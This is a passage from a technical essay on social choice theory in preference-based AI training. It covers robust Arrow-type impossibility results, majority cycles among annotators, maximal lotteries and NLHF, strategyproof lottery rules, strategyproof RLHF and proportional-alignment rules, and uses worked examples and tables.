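Mossel's δ is too small to be useful in practice. If C were 1, a rule 0.1 away from every degenerate rule would be guaranteed to return cycles on at least a share e^(−10²¹) of profiles. Counting profiles gives a better guarantee unless there are more than 5 × 10²⁰ annotators. For small ε, Mossel also proves a bound of ε³/(36n³), which does depend on the number of annotators n. With 1,000 annotators, it implies that a rule more than 9% away from every degenerate rule returns cycles on at least about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ of profiles.

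Keller (2010), in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, found how δ really depends on ε. For m alternatives, he shows that

δ = C(ε/m²)³

is enough, again regardless of the number of annotators, and that the cube is correct apart from logarithmic factors. The constant is still extremely small, because his proof relies on Mossel's theorem for rules that are far from degenerate.

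An example like Keller's shows where the cube comes from. Suppose a rule always ranks C above A. It ranks A above B only on the 1% of profiles with the strongest support for A over B, and B above C only on the 1% with the strongest support for B over C. A cycle requires both of these rare results, which would occur together on one profile in 10,000 if they were independent. But only a third of the annotators who prefer A to B also prefer B to C, so strong support for both is much rarer, and the rule returns a cycle on only a few profiles in a million. The drawback is that the rule ranks A last on about 99% of profiles, whatever the annotators think of A.

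### Keeping the ranking and relaxing independence

A reward function never returns a cycle, so its developer needs to know how rarely it could violate independence instead. The computer scientist Noam Nisan proposed a way to measure this in a blog post, and Mossel gives a corrected version of his argument.

We draw a random profile and then redraw it, keeping every annotator's order of A and B but randomising the rest of their rankings. The rule is η-IIA if, for every pair A and B, the chance that the rule's order of A and B changes is at most η. Arrow's condition requires η = 0.

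We can turn a rule F that always returns a ranking into a rule G that satisfies independence exactly. For each pair, G returns whichever order F returns more often, given how the annotators order that pair. F and G disagree about any one pair on at most a share η of profiles, so they disagree about at least one pair on at most a share m²η/2. Since F never returns a cycle, G can return one only on profiles where the two rules disagree. If η is below 2δ/m², Mossel's or Keller's theorem applies to G, so G must be close to a degenerate rule, and F must be too. This bound doesn't depend on the number of annotators either.

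For three responses and a large pool, we can calculate η for the two main rules from the previous section. Under the Borda rule, each annotator adds one point to the lead of the response they prefer, or two if they rank the third response in between. The third response is in between a third of the time. The leads before and after the redraw have a correlation of 8/9, so the order changes with probability arccos(8/9)/π, or about 15%. The Kemeny rule departs from the majority on A and B only if there is a cycle and the vote between A and B is the narrowest of the three. This happens on about 2.9% of profiles, and η is roughly 5%.

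No rule can improve much on the Kemeny rule. If G gives no annotator much influence and each order of a pair is equally likely, G returns a cycle on at least 8.77% of random profiles in a large pool. F has to disagree with G on all of these profiles, so η must be at least a third of 8.77%, or 2.9%.

In 2020, Dougherty and Heckelman published estimates of how often voting rules violate Arrow's conditions. *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems* (Pandit and Cutrone, 2023) extended their work to 13 voting systems with up to six alternatives, to find the system least likely to violate the conditions. These violation rates, like others, depend on how the testers change the profiles. For example, if we redraw one annotator's ranking instead of everyone's, Borda's 15% violation rate falls towards zero as the pool grows, because one person rarely decides the result.

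Falik and Friedgut (2012), in *Between Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite; A representation theoretic approach*, also change one ranking at a time, but they add up the violations over all annotators. They use a different version of independence, in which a response's place in the aggregate may depend only on the places that annotators give it. The Borda rule violates this version because it calculates each response's points from that response's own places but then ranks the responses by comparing their points.

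Let ε be the sum, over every annotator and response, of the probability that redrawing the annotator's ranking leaves the response in the same place in that ranking but moves it in the aggregate. For m responses, Falik and Friedgut prove that the rule is within a constant times m⁸ε of either a fixed ranking or one annotator's ranking with the places rearranged in a fixed way. The bound depends on the number of annotators only through ε. With 1,000 annotators and three responses, ε is a sum of 3,000 probabilities, so for ε to be 0.001, they must average one in three million. The factor m⁸ is 6,561 for three responses and 100 million for ten.

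The table compares the robust theorems. All of them assume uniformly random profiles.

| Theorem | What holds exactly | What may fail, and how often | How close the rule must be to a bad one | Does the bound depend on the number of annotators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai, three alternatives | Independence, neutrality | Transitivity, below ε | Within Kε of a dictatorship | No |
| Mossel, three alternatives | Independence | Transitivity, below exp(−C/ε²¹) | Within ε of a degenerate rule | No |
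| Mossel, three alternatives and small ε | Independence | Transitivity, below ε³/(36n³) | Within 90ε of a degenerate rule | Yes |
| Keller | Independence | Transitivity, below C(ε/m²)³ | Within ε of a degenerate rule | No |
| Nisan | Transitivity | Independence, below 2δ/m² for each pair | Within about ε of a degenerate rule | No |
| Falik and Friedgut | Transitivity | Independence of places, ε in total | Within a constant times m⁸ε of a fixed ranking or a rearranged dictatorship | Only through ε |

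### When some rankings are more common

Uniformly random profiles are a harsh test because no response is better than another on average. If each annotator instead belongs to one of the three camps in the running example, with the probabilities shown below, we can calculate the chance that the majorities form a cycle.

| Chance of A, B, C | Chance of B, C, A | Chance of C, A, B | Cycle with 10 annotators | Cycle with 1,000 annotators |
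|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 30% | 35% | Almost certain |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 11% | Less than one in a billion |

As the number of annotators grows, their majorities resemble the population's more closely. This makes a cycle more likely if the population has one, as in the top row, and less likely if it doesn't.

In *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, Xia (2020) proves a general version using smoothed analysis, a method computer scientists developed to explain why some algorithms with bad worst cases work well in practice. An adversary assigns each annotator a probability distribution from a fixed set, in which every distribution gives every ranking at least some small minimum probability. Each annotator draws a ranking independently from the assigned distribution. Xia holds the number of alternatives fixed and lets the number of annotators grow.

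If no mixture of the allowed distributions has majorities that form a cycle, even when we count ties as steps, the chance of a cycle falls exponentially as the pool grows, whatever the adversary does. Otherwise, the adversary can keep that chance above some positive level in arbitrarily large pools. Uniformly random rankings fall under the second case because every pair is tied on average, which is why majority voting's 8.77% chance of a cycle doesn't vanish. A polarised population also does if the allowed distributions include one that leans strongly towards each of the three camps, because the adversary can mix them equally to make a cycle.

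In the favourable case, pairwise majority voting satisfies all of Arrow's conditions on nearly every profile. Xia leaves to future work a smoothed version of Arrow's theorem, which would cover other rules.

Xia also applies the method to the impossibility of always picking a single winner while treating annotators alike and alternatives alike. For example, if two annotators have opposite preferences over two responses, any choice favours one of them. Xia proves that such conflicts become rare as the pool grows, and proposes a way to break ties. It considers only rankings whose number of supporters no other ranking shares, and uses the most common of these. In the running example, that ranking is A, B, C, with four supporters. When the allowed distributions can average out to the uniform one, breaking ties by a fixed order of the alternatives can leave a failure rate of about 1/√n under rules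 such as Borda. Xia's tie-breaking reduces it to at most about n^(−m!/4), or n⁻⁶ for four alternatives.

### Why both kinds of result can be true

Mossel's theorem also holds for non-uniform distributions if annotators draw their rankings independently from the same distribution and every ranking has a positive probability. If we give the other three rankings a small probability in the 60/20/20 population, both Mossel's theorem and Xia's apply. Yet under Mossel's theorem rules can't avoid cycles unless they are nearly degenerate, while under Xia's majority voting almost always avoids them.

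The two are consistent because the distance between rules depends on which profiles are likely. With 1,000 annotators from this population, majority voting returns A, B, C on nearly every profile. This makes it extremely close to the degenerate rule that always returns A, B, C, but only because the annotators nearly always agree with that ranking. Unlike the degenerate rule, majority voting would give a different result if their preferences changed, so a rule that is close to degenerate on one population can still be a good rule.

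Annotators who influence each other make a more substantial escape possible. Koehler and Mossel (2020), in *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem*, study a model in which a profile is less likely the more its annotators disagree. Its probability is proportional to

exp(−(β/n) × Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ)),

where d counts the pairs of alternatives that annotators i and j order differently, and the sum covers all pairs of annotators in both orders. The parameter β measures how strongly people pull each other towards agreement. Each annotator, taken alone, is still equally likely to hold any of the six rankings.

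With β below 3/4, a robust version of Arrow's theorem holds. As the pool grows, the chance of a cycle under majority voting approaches

1 − (3/(2π)) × arccos(3/(4β − 9)),

which is 8.8% at β = 0, 3.9% at β = 0.5, and zero at β = 0.75. Above 0.75, cycles become exponentially rare as the number of annotators increases. The whole pool now leans towards a common order, but that order differs from one draw to the next, so no fixed ranking matches the majority's every time. Unless β is very large, no single annotator does either. The robust theorem therefore fails for such a population.

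Agreement between a few people isn't enough to make the robust theorem fail. Koehler and Mossel show that it holds when annotators are paired and each influences only their partner, however strong that influence is.

Training data may resemble the case with a common order. Annotators might share a clear preference on each prompt, though that preference changes between prompts. Majority voting could then avoid cycles on almost every prompt and still reflect the annotators' preferences. This requires the population's preferences on most prompts to be free of cycles by a comfortable margin, and we can't infer from Arrow's theorem whether they are.

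### More annotators or more responses

Xia's result holds the number of responses fixed. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, instead fix the number of annotators, at three or more, and increase the number of responses m. They prove that the chance of at least one majority cycle is at least

1 − c₁ exp(−c₂m),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A reward function can match every majority preference only if there is no cycle (leaving ties aside), so with enough responses it almost certainly gets at least one pair wrong.

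When nine annotators rank responses uniformly at random, any three responses have a 7.8% chance of forming a cycle. Thirty responses can be divided into ten separate groups of three, each with an independent chance of a cycle, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 56%. With 300 responses, it is at least 99.97%.

Liu and colleagues also prove their result for responses of unequal quality. In their Luce model, each response has a weight, and an annotator builds a ranking from the top by repeatedly picking one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay between two fixed positive limits, so the ratio of the best response's weight to the worst's can't grow without bound as responses are added.

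In this model, adding annotators and adding responses can have opposite effects on the chance of a cycle. Suppose three responses have weights 3, 2 and 1. The population then has a clear majority order, so by Xia's theorem the chance of a cycle goes to zero as we add annotators. But if we keep the same annotators and keep adding responses with weights between 1 and 3, a cycle becomes almost certain.

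Even with a very large pool of annotators, adding responses soon makes a complete majority ranking unlikely. Mossel shows that for uniformly random preferences, the probability that all the majorities among m responses form a ranking falls roughly as exp(−m^(5/3)), up to a constant in the exponent. The probability of a Condorcet winner falls more slowly, at close to 1/m. With a fixed number of annotators, it falls more slowly still. Liu and colleagues find that it falls as m^(−1/2) for three annotators and m^(−0.8) for nine, ignoring logarithmic factors. They find the same rates in the Luce model.

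However, requiring that there be no cycles at all is a pass-or-fail test that gets harder to pass with every response we add. With nine annotators and uniformly random rankings, the expected share of triples that form a cycle is 7.8% whether there are three responses or 300. A reward function that fails Liu and colleagues' test could therefore still agree with the majority on most pairs.

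## What changes when the output is a probability distribution over responses?

When majority preferences form a cycle, any ranking contradicts at least one majority. But a language model can return A to some users and C to others, so the developer can divide the probability between the responses instead of ranking them.

Lotteries also let us grade a rule exactly, for example by the lowest probability it ever gives to a Condorcet winner. Mixing rules produces intermediate grades. If one rule guarantees a Condorcet winner 50% and another guarantees it nothing, using the first 40% of the time and the second otherwise guarantees it 20%. Researchers can therefore give some of these frontiers as formulas that hold for any number of responses.

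### Two lotteries for the ten annotators

The simplest lottery, called random dictatorship, picks an annotator at random and returns that person's first choice. In the running example, it returns A with probability 0.4, and B and C with probability 0.3 each. A rule that picks the response with the most Borda points returns A with probability 1.

A maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats. If we draw one response from it and another from any rival lottery, on average at least half the annotators prefer the first. A Condorcet winner gets all the probability. If three responses form a cycle, the probability of each is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the running example, the margin is four votes between B and C, two between C and A, and four between A and B, so the maximal lottery gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

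We can check this against a policy that always returns A. The lottery draws A 40% of the time, which counts as half a win. It draws B 20% of the time, which 30% of annotators prefer to A, and C 40% of the time, which 60% prefer to A. The average is

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.5.

Policies that always return B or always return C also do no better than even.

In 2024, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), a training method whose target is this lottery. The developer trains a preference model to estimate what share of people prefer one response to another. Two policies then play a game in which each is trained to produce the response that more people prefer. At the equilibrium, neither policy can do better by changing. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that the equilibrium policy is a maximal lottery, a rule that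 Peter Fishburn studied in 1984. A preference model doesn't have to rank the responses, so it can represent a cycle that no reward function can.

Maximal lotteries can reward dishonesty. Suppose one of the four annotators who rank A, B, C reports B, A, C instead. A's margin over B falls from four votes to two, and the lottery becomes (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). By ranking A lower, the annotator has raised its probability from 40% to 50% and cut the probability of C, their last choice, from 40% to 25%. Maximal lotteries are therefore not monotonic either, since A would lose probability if the annotator moved it back to the top.

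### How much can a strategyproof lottery guarantee?

A lottery rule is strategyproof if no annotator can increase their expected utility by misreporting, for any utilities consistent with their ranking. Random dictatorship meets this condition because an annotator's report matters only if the developer draws that annotator, in which case naming their true favourite gives them the best result.

Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that there are few other possibilities. Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2022) restate his results in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*. Every strategyproof rule is a mixture of strategyproof rules of two kinds: those that depend on only one annotator's ranking, and those that choose between only two fixed responses. If the rule must also give no probability to a response when everyone prefers some other response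 to it, only random dictatorships remain. (These include versions that draw some annotators more often than others.)

Random dictatorship never returns a compromise response that is nobody's favourite. If three or more annotators all have different favourites but the same second choice, that second choice is the Condorcet winner, but random dictatorship cannot select it.

No strategyproof rule can always choose the Condorcet winner when one exists. Suppose three annotators report the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. The majorities form a cycle, and the rule must give some response a positive probability, say A (the argument is the same for the others). Suppose the first annotator's true ranking is A > C > B. If they report it, C beats both other responses and is certain to win. If they report A > B > C instead, they create the cycle and give A a chance, so they gain by misreporting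 if they value A highly enough.

Brandt and colleagues therefore grade both conditions. A rule is α-Condorcet-consistent if it always gives a Condorcet winner a probability of at least α. It is β-ex post efficient if it never gives a dominated response a probability above β. A response is dominated if there is another response that everyone prefers to it. An ideal rule would have α = 1 and β = 0. They also measure the largest weight a random dictatorship can have when a strategyproof rule is written as a mixture of a random dictatorship and another strategyproof rule.

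The comparison covers four strategyproof rules. The uniform lottery gives every response the same probability, whatever the annotators prefer. The randomised Borda rule gives each response a probability proportional to its Borda points. The randomised Copeland rule picks two responses at random and returns the one the majority prefers, tossing a coin if they tie. In the table, m is the number of responses and n the number of annotators.

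| Rule | α | β | Random-dictatorship share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Uniform lottery | 1/m | 1/m | 0 |
| Randomised Borda, n even | 1/m + 2/(mn) | 2(m − 2)/(m(m − 1)) | 2/(m(m − 1)) |
| Randomised Copeland | 2/m | 2(m − 2)/(m(m − 1)) | 0 |

The next table applies these rules to the running example and to the profile from the Borda discussion, in which the three annotators who rank B first move it to the bottom. In that second profile, six annotators rank C, A, B and four rank A, B, C, so C is the Condorcet winner and everyone prefers A to B.

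| Rule | Running example (A, B, C) | After B moves to the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Always the Borda winner | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Maximal lottery | (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Random dictatorship | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.4, 0, 0.6) |
| Randomised Copeland | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.33, 0, 0.67) |
| Randomised Borda | (0.37, 0.33, 0.30) | (0.47, 0.13, 0.40) |

With at least three annotators, no strategyproof rule can guarantee that a Condorcet winner is chosen with probability greater than 2/m, where m is the number of responses. The randomised Copeland rule achieves this bound because a Condorcet winner is in the random pair with probability 2/m and wins whenever it is in the pair.

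Brandt and colleagues use a theorem by Barberà to show that no rule does better. Every strategyproof rule that treats annotators alike and responses alike is a mixture of two types. The first type divides a probability of 2/(m(m − 1)) between the two responses in each pair, depending on how many annotators prefer each. A response belongs to m − 1 pairs, so it gets at most 2/m. The second type gives a response points for its position in each ranking, so reordering the other responses doesn't change its probability. For at least half the responses, such a reordering can make the response a Condorcet winner. Each of these responses must therefore already have a probability of at least α, and because probabilities sum to 1, α is again at most 2/m. Rules that treat annotators or responses unequally can do no better, because averaging such a rule over all relabellings produces one that treats them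 equally without lowering the guarantee.

Raising α also costs efficiency. For at least four responses and five annotators, Brandt and colleagues prove that

β ≥ α × (m − 2)/(m − 1).

The only rules on this line that treat all annotators alike and all responses alike are mixtures of random dictatorship and randomised Copeland. The table shows the end of the line where α is largest and the midpoint, where the developer uses each rule half the time.

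| Responses | Largest α | Smallest β at that α | α of the equal mixture | β of the equal mixture | α and β of the uniform lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 33.3% | 25% | 16.7% | 25% |
| 10 | 20% | 17.8% | 10% | 8.9% | 10% |
| 100 | 2% | 1.98% | 1% | 0.99% | 1% |

With ten responses, the equal mixture guarantees a Condorcet winner no higher probability than the uniform lottery does, and it puts only a slightly lower limit on the probability of dominated responses. Judged by these worst-case guarantees, a developer who requires full strategyproofness and wants a Condorcet winner to have a 10% chance gains little from collecting preferences. However, the rules behave quite differently on particular profiles, as the earlier table shows.

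Allowing dominated responses a little probability still leaves few alternatives to random dictatorship. If β, the most probability a dominated response can get, is at most (1 − ε)/m with m responses, then at least a share ε of the rule is a random dictatorship. With ten responses and a β of 1%, that share is at least 90%.

### Annotators with a clear favourite

These results require that no voter can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever their utilities. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, requires this only for utilities in a chosen set and asks how decisive a rule can then be.

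His measure of decisiveness is k-unanimity: a response that all but k annotators rank first must get a probability of 1. Unlike the quotas discussed earlier, this condition counts first places rather than votes on pairs. A rule called RD_k satisfies it by choosing such a response whenever one exists and using random dictatorship otherwise. It is strategyproof for annotators whose utilities satisfy

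u(1) − u(2) ≥ k × (u(2) − u(m)),

where u(1) is the utility of an annotator's first choice, u(2) that of their second and u(m) that of their last.

An example with ten annotators and k = 2 shows where the condition comes from. Seven annotators rank B first, two rank C first, and one ranks A first, B second and C third. If everyone is honest, random dictatorship selects A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. If the annotator who prefers A claims to prefer B, then B has eight first places and is certain to win. That annotator loses a 10% chance of getting A instead of B, but avoids a 20% chance of getting C instead of B. Lying therefore raises their expected utility unless the utility gap between A and B is at least twice the gap between B and C. The condition holds if A, B and C have utilities of 10, 3 and 0, but not if they have utilities of 10, 9 and 0.

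If annotators may be almost indifferent between their two favourite responses, random dictatorship's guarantee is again close to the best possible. Suppose the set of allowed utilities includes some for which the gap between first and second choice is at most ε/2 times the gap between second and third. A rule that is strategyproof for that set and gives dominated responses no probability can't guarantee a probability above ℓ/n + ε to a response that ℓ of the n annotators rank first. With ε = 0.1, it can't guarantee more than 90% to a response that eight of ten annotators rank first.

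Condorcet winners are harder to accommodate. With three responses, a rule that picks the Condorcet winner for certain if there is one, and otherwise picks among all three uniformly at random, is strategyproof for annotators whose three utilities are equally spaced. With four or more responses, Lederer finds that no strategyproof rule always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one. This holds for any non-empty set of utilities that meets mild symmetry conditions, even if the set contains only one utility function for each ranking. So a developer who knew exactly how everyone's utilities were spaced would still have to give up either strategyproofness or the guarantee of picking the Condorcet winner.

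### When annotators try to influence the reward

Annotators influence a policy during training through their comparisons, and the developer usually wants a policy with a high average reward across annotators. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* how misreporting can affect that average. As in Dai and Fleisig's model, each annotator's reward depends on private weights for the features of a response.

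Suppose the features are detail and warmth. One annotator cares only about detail and the other only about warmth, each with a weight of 1. Response X has half a unit of each feature, and response Y has three quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. If both annotators report their weights truthfully, the totals are 1 for X and 0.75 for Y, so the developer should choose X. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth by reporting a weight of −1, the two weights on warmth cancel out. X's apparent total falls to 0.5 and the developer chooses Y. The first annotator's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

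Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that even one strategic annotator can make the learned policy almost arbitrarily bad under an existing method that maximises a cautious estimate of total reward. In their example, the annotator exaggerates a preference on a feature that nobody cares about, which steers the policy away from what everyone else wants.

Strategyproofness limits the average reward a method can guarantee here too. With k annotators, any strategyproof method has a worst case in which it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, however much data the developer collects. The proof turns the learning problem into an election, where a strategyproof rule either follows one annotator or considers only two fixed responses. The first kind does badly if everyone else disagrees with that annotator, and the second does badly if both responses are nearly worthless.

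Random dictatorship, which picks an annotator at random and returns their favourite response, can give every annotator much less reward than a compromise would. Suppose each of ten annotators has a different favourite, worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and all ten value a shared second choice at 0.99. Random dictatorship gives each annotator an average reward of 0.1, while always returning the second choice would give them 0.99.

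Kleine Buening and colleagues propose accepting approximate strategyproofness. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, estimates each annotator's weights separately and takes the median for each feature. It chooses the policy with the best worst case across all sets of weights consistent with the data. The median limits the effect of exaggeration. If five annotators give a feature the weights 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, both the mean and the median are 3. If the last annotator reports 100 instead, the mean rises to 22 and the median stays at 3.

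Suppose there are d features and each of k annotators makes n comparisons. If the comparisons cover the possible policies well, an annotator can gain at most an amount of order √(d/n) by misreporting, ignoring logarithmic factors. The policy's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount of order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

The second term grows with the number of annotators. With ten times as many annotators, the developer would need a hundred times as many comparisons from each to keep it constant. The first term comes from using medians instead of means. It can shrink as annotators are added only if the medians and means converge, which they would not do in a population with very skewed weights.

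The method also assumes that policies can vary each feature's average level independently, across a box-shaped range. This is implausible for text. For example, a developer can't maximize both brevity and detail, and the theorem gives no guarantee when features conflict like this.

### Giving each camp its share

A policy can fail to represent everyone even when annotators report their preferences honestly. If 51% of annotators prefer A to B, a maximal lottery and the Borda rule both return A every time. If two in every hundred annotators then switch from A to B, both rules return B every time. Kim and colleagues propose two axioms to prevent this.

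Let w_k be the share of annotators who rank response k first, and π(k) the probability that the policy returns it. α-population-proportional alignment requires

π(k) / w_k ≥ α

for every response that somebody ranks first. The α here is a different grade from Brandt and colleagues' α, and it may vary with the profile, though it must always be positive. A grade of 1 means that the policy matches the shares exactly. In the running example the maximal lottery gives B a probability of 0.2 although 30% of annotators rank it first, so its ratio is 2/3. Always returning A has a ratio of 0.

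γ-population-bounded manipulability limits what a camp can gain by misreporting together. However the annotators who favour response k change their rankings, its probability must not exceed

γ₁w_k + γ₂, where γ₁ + γ₂ = 1 and γ₁ > 0.

A camp can therefore make its favourite certain only if it includes everybody. The best grade is γ₁ = 1, which limits each camp to its own share.

The Borda rule violates this axiom for every γ₁. Kim and colleagues give a profile in which 30% of people rank A, B, C, 45% rank B, A, C and 25% rank C, A, B. The average Borda points are 1.3 for A, 1.2 for B and 0.5 for C, so A wins. If the 45% pretend to rank B, C, A, the averages become 0.85, 1.2 and 0.95, so B is certain to win although less than half the population ranks it first.

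The table shows which rules satisfy the two new axioms, monotonicity, and a weak form of unanimity. The weak form requires only that if everybody prefers one response to another, the first gets at least as much probability. The last column shows whether a developer can compute the rule from the share of annotators who prefer each response in every pair. (Kim and colleagues use the Borda rule to represent RLHF, because rewards fitted with the Bradley–Terry model follow the Borda order if every pair counts equally.)

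| Rule | Monotonicity | Weak unanimity | Proportional alignment | Bounded manipulability | Computable from pairwise shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the Borda winner | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Maximal lottery | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Random dictatorship | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kim and colleagues' rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Random dictatorship passes every test except the last. Suppose that in one population, a third of people rank A, B, C, a third rank B, A, C and a third rank C, A, B. In another, two thirds rank A, B, C and one third rank C, B, A. In both, two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer A to C, and two thirds prefer B to C. But the first-choice shares are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) in the first population and (2/3, 0, 1/3) in the second, so the pairwise percentages don't determine the shares that random dictatorship uses as probabilities.

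A developer could avoid the problem by asking annotators to pick their favourite from all the responses. That is feasible for a short list, but most preference datasets contain only comparisons of pairs.

### Estimating first-choice shares from comparisons

Pairwise percentages do limit the possible shares. Everyone who ranks A first also prefers A to B and A to C, so the share who rank it first can't exceed the support for A in either comparison. For each response i, the cap is

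u_i = the smallest share of annotators who prefer i to any one other response.

Kim and colleagues make each probability proportional to the cap:

π(i) = u_i / (u_1 + … + u_m).

In the running example, A's lowest support is 40%, against C. B's is 30%, against A, and C's is 30%, against B. Each of these figures caps that option's true share. The caps add up to 1, as do the true shares, so each share must equal its cap. In this example, the pairwise percentages are therefore enough to determine the shares, and the rule returns (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the same as random dictatorship.

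The caps usually add up to more than 1. In the two populations above they are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so the rule returns (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) for both. Whichever population is real, each response gets at least three quarters of its share. In general, the proportionality grade is at least 1 divided by the sum of the caps, and the developer can calculate this lower bound from the comparisons alone.

With m responses, no method that uses only pairwise percentages can guarantee a ratio of probability to share above 2/m on every profile. If annotators split evenly on every pair, nothing in the data favours any response, so the safest choice is the uniform lottery. But half the annotators may rank one response first while the other half rank it last. That response then has a share of 1/2 and a probability of 1/m, so its ratio is 2/m, or 2% with 100 responses.

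The rule satisfies bounded manipulability with γ₁ = γ₂ = 1/2, so a camp with 40% of the annotators can never push its favourite above 70%. A more precise bound is

u_k / (u_k + 1 − w_k).

In the running example u_k equals w_k, so this bound also equals w_k, and no camp can raise its favourite's probability. But the rule is not strategyproof in general. It gives dominated responses no probability, and by Gibbard's theorem only a random dictatorship can do that and be strategyproof. Kim and colleagues' bound covers only the probability of a camp's favourite, so annotators who also care about their lower choices may still have a reason to misreport.

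Proportionality counts only first choices, but the gap between caps and shares can leave room for compromise. In the example of ten annotators with different favourites and the same second choice, 90% prefer the shared second choice to any given favourite, so its cap is 0.9, while each favourite has a cap of 0.1. The rule gives the compromise a probability of 47% and each favourite 5%, whereas random dictatorship would never return the compromise because nobody ranks it first.

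### Proportionality against the Condorcet winner

No rule can satisfy proportional alignment and always choose the Condorcet winner. With two responses and a split of 51 to 49, choosing the winner leaves 49% of annotators with nothing. Kim and colleagues therefore add a parameter β that moves the policy from one goal to the other (it has nothing to do with β-ex post efficiency):

π(i) is proportional to u_i × exp(βu_i).

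At β = 0 this is the original rule. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the response with the highest cap, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one. In the running example, β = 1 gives (0.42, 0.29, 0.29) and β = 10 gives (0.64, 0.18, 0.18). As β goes to infinity, the probability of returning A approaches 1, although A isn't a Condorcet winner.

Suppose there are ten responses and at least 60% of annotators prefer the Condorcet winner to each of the others. The Condorcet winner's cap is then at least 0.6, and the other caps are at most 0.4. In this case, β = 20 is large enough to give the Condorcet winner a probability of at least 90%.

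Kim and colleagues tested this trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens dataset, drawing 100,000 pairwise comparisons in each of 50 runs. The win rate is how often people prefer the policy's film to one chosen uniformly at random. The baselines are the Borda rule for RLHF and the maximal lottery for NLHF.

| Method | Win rate | Proportionality grade |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 0.778 | 0 |
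| NLHF | 0.771 | 0 |
| Kim and colleagues' rule, β = 0 | 0.599 | 0.487 |
| The same rule, largest β | 0.778 | 0 |

A camp that misreported its preferences could raise the probability of its favourite response by an average of 0.061 under RLHF, 0.012 under NLHF, and less than 0.001 under the new rule with β = 1.

Kim and colleagues consider the caps, which averaged 0.189, a meaningfully tight estimate of the shares. With 20 films the true shares average 0.05, so the caps were, on average, nearly four times the true shares. The caps would guarantee only about 0.26, and the rule did considerably better.

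They also fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The first task asked for a favourite colour, with ten possible answers and 1,000 simulated annotators. The other tasks used prompts from the Alpaca-GPT4 dataset and two simulated groups making up 80% and 20% of the population. The groups differed in either the level of expertise they wanted (an answer for a primary-school pupil or for a PhD student) or the style they wanted (friendly or unfriendly). GPT-4.1 wrote the responses and judged which group each output suited. Here the win rate compares the trained model with the original one.

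| Task | Win rate, β = 0 | Grade, β = 0 | Win rate, β = 1 | Grade, β = 1 | Win rate, DPO | Grade, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.616 | 0.088 | 0.843 | 0.0003 | 0.857 | 0.000 |
| Expertise | 0.761 | 0.143 | 0.764 | 0.127 | 0.770 | 0.132 |
| Style | 0.840 | 0.501 | 0.853 | 0.364 | 0.848 | 0.379 |

The colour task shows the expected trade-off clearly, but the other two tasks show it only weakly. With only two competing responses, the caps always reveal the shares, so the formula should match the population exactly, but the trained models reached grades of only 0.14 and 0.50. On the expertise task, the method hardly differed from DPO. Kim and colleagues attribute the weak trade-off largely to noise in GPT-4.1's classifications and call measuring proportionality in language models an open problem. I think the experiments support the formula better than they support the training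 procedure.

### Can a different game produce proportional lotteries?

NLHF scores each pair of responses by the share t of annotators who prefer the first. A different payoff might give each camp its share. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, replace t with a payoff Ψ(t) and work out which choices of Ψ preserve NLHF's desirable properties.

One of these properties involves the Smith set, the smallest group of responses that each beat every response outside the group. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member of the set. In the running example, the set contains all three responses. A method is Smith-consistent if its policy returns only members of the Smith set. The table gives the exact conditions, assuming that no pair is tied and that Ψ has no jump at 1/2.

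| Property | Condition for every t | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Always returns a Condorcet winner if there is one | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t above 1/2 | Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2 |
| Also mixes several responses if there is none | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) | The same |
| Smith consistency | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) | The same |

The first row is easy to satisfy, because the payoff only has to be on the correct side of Ψ(1/2). The policy still finds the Condorcet winner if the preference model misjudges the size of every majority, as long as it picks the right winner in each pair. Smith consistency is harder to satisfy, because the payoffs for a pair in its two orders must balance, so a preference model's estimates for "A over B" and "B over A" must add up to 1. Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use do not guarantee this.

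Smith consistency conflicts with proportional shares whenever some annotators rank a response outside the Smith set first. If six annotators rank C first and four rank A first, the Smith set contains only C, so A gets zero probability. This conflict doesn't arise in the running example, because every response is in the Smith set, but even there no Smith-consistent payoff produces the proportional shares (0.4, 0.3, 0.3).

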